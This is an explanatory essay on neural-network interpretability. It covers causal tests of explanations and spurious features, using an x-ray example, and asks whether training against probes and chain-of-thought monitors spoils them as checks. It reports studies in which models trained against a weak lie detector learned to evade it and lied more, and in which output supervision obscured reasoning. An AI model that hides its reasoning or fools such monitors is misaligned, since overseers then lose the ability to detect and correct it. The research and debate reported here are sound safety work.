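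Later researchers moved from single neurons to directions and whole activations. For example, the edit that changed Claude's planned rhyme is the kind of causal test that the GPT-4 descriptions mostly failed. *CAuSE* (2025), which produces written explanations for classifiers, includes swaps in training. Its loss penalises differences between two networks' outputs after matching swaps.

### The layers before the last step

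Knowing that network A's score is exactly 4*c* doesn't show how the network computes *c*. Suppose a fourth network, D, also computes 4*c*, but its *c* comes from a small mark that one hospital prints on x-rays with bone spurs. In that hospital's data, *c* matches the label perfectly. Switching *c* off lowers the score by 4, as predicted, and *c* accounts for the entire score. Every statement about the last step is true, even though D's *c* depends on the printed mark rather than the bone.

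Interventions on *c* can't reveal this, because they overwrite *c* and so bypass everything that produced it. The same holds when a person corrects a concept in a bottleneck, or edits one in Steerling-8B, where the exact sum starts only after 32 layers have run. More generally, as Barez and colleagues note, a description of what an activation contains treats it in isolation, whereas much of a model's behaviour comes from components that interact across layers.

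*Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows that a swap near the output may reveal little. The task, given to GPT-2, was again to name the person who receives something. The paper compared a circuit that extra training had condensed into fewer connections, a circuit from the model without that training, and the unmodified model. When the swap replaced the components that write the final name, the three scored 99.5%, 98.5% and 99.5%, respectively. Swapping an earlier step that feeds those components separated the three much more clearly.

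An explanation can cover earlier steps of the computation if its causal model includes variables for them, as the digit program did. Each added variable needs its own place in the network and its own swaps, and the explanation still doesn't show how the network computes the earliest variable.

### Readable neurons and hidden features

Pressure to make a network readable can also move computation to where nobody looks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the design of Anthropic's language models so that more neurons would respond to one recognisable thing. They specified no concept names. They replaced a standard step in each layer with

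$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest. A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors giving each important feature its own neuron.

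This change alone made the models perform only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step, restored the lost performance.

Some of the researchers then examined each of 600 neurons for a minute or two without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

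But the rescaling step may have undone part of the change. It enlarges a signal that is small overall, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can shrink in the SoLU step and grow back right after. One researcher sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the rescaling, many more of the weak activations had nothing to do with those words. This check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which. The models also performed worse without the rescaling, which also suggests that it lets spread-out features through.

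Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the readable activations could wrongly believe they understood all the features. They still considered the design an improvement, because they understood more neurons than before. They later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active may have several when weakly active. This is especially so once developers optimise for clear strong activations. In the x-ray example, the design may have made *r* harder to find while making *c* easier to read.

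### Which tests tell the networks apart?

Networks with equal conformity should behave alike in new tests if conformity were enough to show how a network computes its answer. The four x-ray networks all match the "bone spurs" label on ordinary x-rays. The table shows how they respond to three tests. Each test starts from an x-ray with spurs on which every variable is 1 and the score is 4. The named share is based on the sizes of the contributions, regardless of sign.

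| Network | Change when *c* is switched off | Named share | Score on an unusual x-ray with spurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4*c* | −4 | 100% | 4 |
| B: 0.5*c* + 3.5*r* | −0.5 | 12.5% | 0.5 if *r* is 0 |
| C: 4*c* + 2*r* − 2*q* | −4 | 50% | 6 if only *q* is 0 |
| D: 4*c*, with *c* read from the hospital's mark | −4 | 100% | 0 if the mark is missing |

Switching *c* off exposes only B, while measuring coverage exposes both B and C. A tester can expose D only with unusual inputs, and only if they think of removing the mark.

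Intervening on the unlabelled variables also helps. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) value interventions because they give causal evidence instead of correlations, but note that the effect of changing one neuron can depend on which others change. In C, switching off *r* alone lowers the score by 2, while switching off *r* and *q* together leaves it unchanged, so a test that removes the whole unlabelled part at once would miss the problem.

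How many of these tests a network has to pass depends on how people want to use it. A radiologist who only needs to know what a correction will do can rely on the first test. A hospital that wants to use the network on its own x-rays also needs results on pictures unlike the training data. An auditor who has to rule out a hidden influence needs measured coverage and some evidence about how the network computes the named variables.

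## Does training on an explanation ruin it as a check on the network?

Training on an explanation can ruin it as a check, because training can often change what the explanation tool detects without changing the network in the way its developers wanted. Suppose network D predicts "bone spurs" from a mark that one hospital prints on its x-rays. An auditor's probe finds that mark in the network's activations, and the developers add the probe's score to the loss. Training can lower the score by making the network ignore the mark, or by making it encode the mark in a direction that the probe doesn't read. The probe detects no mark in either case, so the auditor can't use it to tell which happened.

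### How a test loses its value

Matt MacDermott works through the arithmetic in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). Imagine developers with a long list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals they didn't intend. They also have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. If they save the test for the end and discard every AI that fails, the chance that a passing AI is aligned is

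$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

If they put the test in the loss instead, and a small change to the weights is enough to pass it, nearly every AI will pass. Aligned and misaligned AIs are then about equally likely to pass, so the chance stays near 10%. MacDermott concedes that this second figure is a judgement, since nobody can be sure how the extra loss term would change training.

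Developers who save the test need between five and six attempts on average, because only 18% of the AIs pass. A weak test helps much less. If 1% of the ideas work and aligned AIs are only twice as likely to pass, passing raises the chance that an AI is aligned from 1% to 2%. The calculation also treats the ideas as independent, but they might mostly succeed or mostly fail together.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, states this worry as a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). An AI produces an output X by some method M, and people inspect M with a technique T. The rule, as quoted by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), is: "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." Mowshowitz argues that people use T to detect misbehavior, and that training on T teaches the model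 to defeat it. Read literally, the rule would also forbid concept bottlenecks, which involve training a network's internal variables.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* notes that training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning has produced misbehaviour the monitor can't detect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, all else equal, developers prefer not to train such reasoning to "look nice".

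### The replies of 2026

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that the question is empirical. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), which surveys the dispute, quotes him at length. All training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why developers may train on a model's outputs but not on its internals. Internals might reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

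Nanda thinks much depends on how strongly the training signal pushes against the tool. Training tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss, so fooling a probe only has to be harder than learning the desired behaviour. Work by FAR, an AI safety organisation, is consistent with this. According to the same survey, models trained by reinforcement learning against a lie detector learned to evade it when it caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and then lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught over 80% of lies, or when training strongly penalised drifting from an honest starting model.

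Nanda also thinks it matters whether developers retrain the tool as the model trains. If a model evades a fixed probe, developers can probably fit a new one afterwards. If they refit the probe throughout training, the model may end up with representations that no such probe can read. However, he expects refitting to make the training more effective.

Bronson Schoen objected that developers need a check further upstream than whatever they train on. If they train on behaviour, they can still inspect the model's reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may only have hidden it from the last check they had. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, so more flexible probes may work where simple ones fail,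 and a probe for one concept may keep working when another fails.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes making such tools part of training, which it calls "intentional design". The tools would show what a model is about to learn from each example, and developers would choose which lessons it keeps. For instance, a training text might contain arithmetic problems solved in pirate speech. A sparse autoencoder can split the change that training would make into labelled directions, some for arithmetic and some for talking like a pirate. Deleting the pirate directions fails because the model learns to represent pirate speech another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against the training signal, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation computes how to change each weight). This might avoid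 the most obvious kind of evasion, but developers can only choose among the lessons that their tools identify. Training can still change anything the autoencoder misses, which is part of the unexplained remainder.

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models, but thinks a different design could avoid the problem. In his simplified picture of the human brain, beliefs and desires are separate and are learned in different ways. A tool could read the beliefs and adjust the reward, but the reward would change only the desires, so training would put no direct pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable.

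A few days later, he added a correction. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, and only one triggers the alarm. The reward won't create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make the system more likely to use it again. He still considers the design more promising than the same training in a language model, which has no such separation.

### Goodfire's experiment with probes as rewards

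In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's approach on false factual claims. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web to check claims made by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a weaker, open model from Google. They then trained four probes on the results. Two locate claims in Gemma's text and estimate whether each is false. The other two estimate whether Gemma has properly corrected or retracted a false claim.

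During reinforcement learning, Gemma reviewed each suspicious claim and kept, retracted or corrected it. The reward was the relevant probe's score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so Gemma couldn't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations without changing what it wrote.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, which Prasad and colleagues divide into three parts:

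| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the text make later claims more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections fix or retract the claims themselves | 13 |

Only the ten points measure a change in what the model writes unaided. The other 48 require the probes to run alongside it, and the system also picks the best of 32 candidate corrections each time. Inserting the untrained model's corrections already gives 24.9 of the 35 points, according to Goodfire's announcement of *Features as Rewards*. The ten points seem to reflect better accuracy rather than fewer claims, since the trained model made almost as many per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6). The rewards cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,064 for having Gemini check everything.

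After training, the reward probes identified good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. Goodfire concludes that changing the behaviour was easier than changing the representations, though it calls the result "only a first data point".

This result is reassuring, but it is a weaker answer to Mowshowitz than it seems, because the reward never depended on the trained model's activations. Training therefore gave the model no direct incentive to hide anything in them. The model could still have learned to write text that misleads the frozen copy. Gemini's checks of the final answers suggest that this wasn't a large problem, although Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes. Prasad and colleagues say that evasion might still appear with more training.

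### When the probe reads the model in training

A riskier version puts the probe's score for the model in training directly into the loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests it. If $z(h_t)$ is the probe's score for the activation at token *t*, and a positive score indicates dishonesty, the loss for a single probe is

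$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max\big(0,\, 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and one with a score of −1 or below adds nothing. The KL term keeps the model close to the original on ordinary requests.

When the researchers used fixed probes for harmfulness, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept complying with harmful requests. They then updated the probes after every training step, and harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, they measured how often the model avoided contradicting its stated beliefs under pressure. This honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them.

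Updating the probe left the model readable, though Nanda had feared it wouldn't. Newly trained linear probes distinguished honest from dishonest text with a score of 0.98 to 0.99 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.99 for the original model. For harmfulness, the new probes scored 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for the original.

These figures come from a fixed collection of labelled texts. They show that the model still represents the difference between honesty and dishonesty, but a probe might do worse on the lies that the trained model still tells. The loss also didn't specify what a good answer looks like. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused openly, and often reinterpreted requests as harmless or produced broken text.

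### Facts about the input, or a verdict on the network

Mowshowitz's rule treats all training on internals alike, but the incentive to hide information depends on where the target comes from. Let *h*(*x*) be the network's activation for an input *x*. Compare these two losses:

$$L_{\text{fact}} = \text{Loss}\big(\text{head}(h(x)),\, y\big), \qquad L_{\text{verdict}} = r\big(h(x)\big)$$

In $L_{\text{fact}}$, the target *y* is a fact about the input, such as a radiologist's label for bone spurs. If the network hides the spurs from the head, the head makes more mistakes and the loss rises. In $L_{\text{verdict}}$, *r* is a tool's estimate of something undesirable, such as reliance on the hospital's mark. The network can lower this loss by hiding the mark from the tool, even if it still uses the mark.

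| Training method | Where the target comes from | Can hiding information lower the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottlenecks, the concept loss in Steerling-8B, RECAP | Labels for the input | Not for the labelled content |
| Swap training | The answers of a chosen program | Not on the swaps in training |
| Penalties on gradients or on a background direction | A measurement of the network's sensitivity | Yes |
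| Pulling activations towards their descriptions | A reconstruction of the activation | Yes, by discarding information |
| A probe's score in the loss | The probe's verdict on the network | Yes |
| Goodfire's rewards | Probes on a frozen copy that reads the text | Only through the text |

The boundary between the two kinds of target isn't perfectly sharp. A mask that marks the background as irrelevant records a fact about the picture, but the gradient penalty enforces it by measuring the network. Updated probes also mix the two, because labelled texts keep correcting the probe used to evaluate the network. Rewards for self-explanation compare a model's words with its behaviour, so their target is factual only while the behaviour stays fixed.

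Machine-written labels belong in the same category as facts as long as they are based on the input and not on the network. If CLIP labels water as "boat", the target is wrong, but training still doesn't reward the network for hiding water. Training on correct facts removes any reward for hiding bone spurs, but it doesn't prevent leakage or make the answer depend on the variable.

### Keeping some checks out of training

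As a practical safeguard, developers can reserve some probes, labels and test inputs before training and use them only at the end. For the x-ray network, they could set aside pictures with the hospital's mark removed. If the network fails on these pictures, the developers can discard it or change their training method. If they train on the pictures instead, they need new ones for the next check.

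Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested reserved probes directly in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, write five replies to each toxic comment, then trained it to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. Either a text classifier or probes on the model's activations judged the replies' toxicity. Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic. The probe columns give the chance that a probe scores a toxic reply as more toxic than a non-toxic one.

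| Judge during training | Toxic replies afterwards | Reserved probes | Probes retrained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The reserved probes remained accurate after training on other probes. Surprisingly, they were least accurate after training on the text classifier, which didn't use the activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing between replies by a probe's score pushes the model to preserve the information the probe uses.

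They also tried adding a fixed probe's score to the loss while the model learned from toxic text. That probe then scored 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty, but retrained probes reached 0.973. The penalised probe's small loss of accuracy is consistent with partial evasion. However, the penalty had little effect on toxicity, as 35% of replies were toxic with it and 38% without it. All these results come from single, noisy runs. Toxicity is also easy to see in a model's output, so the results are weak evidence about deception.

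Even a probe kept out of training may work less well afterwards. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model was trained on an ordinary coding reward that didn't involve the probe. Even when a probe was refitted at each stage, its score fell to 0.792. Developers therefore need to reserve labelled data as well as finished probes, so that they can fit a new probe to the final network, as Dingeto did for RECAP. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that written reasoning can also become less revealing, even when developers train only on outputs.

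A check kept out of training also has to fail in different cases from the tools used in training. Two linear probes for the same concept may miss the same cases, even if they learned from different examples. Goodfire proposes using fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and saving slower ones, such as models that answer questions about activations, for the final test. It acknowledges that this proposal is hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions about how networks store information may fail together.

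Developers can also break the separation by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the training signal. One of these errors went unnoticed for a long time.

The better a check is, the more developers lose by spoiling it. In a 2026 test reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, AI agents predicted how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This result supports Nanda's point that interpretability has not yet been shown to be useful as a final test, but it is equally a reason to doubt those tools as a guide for training.
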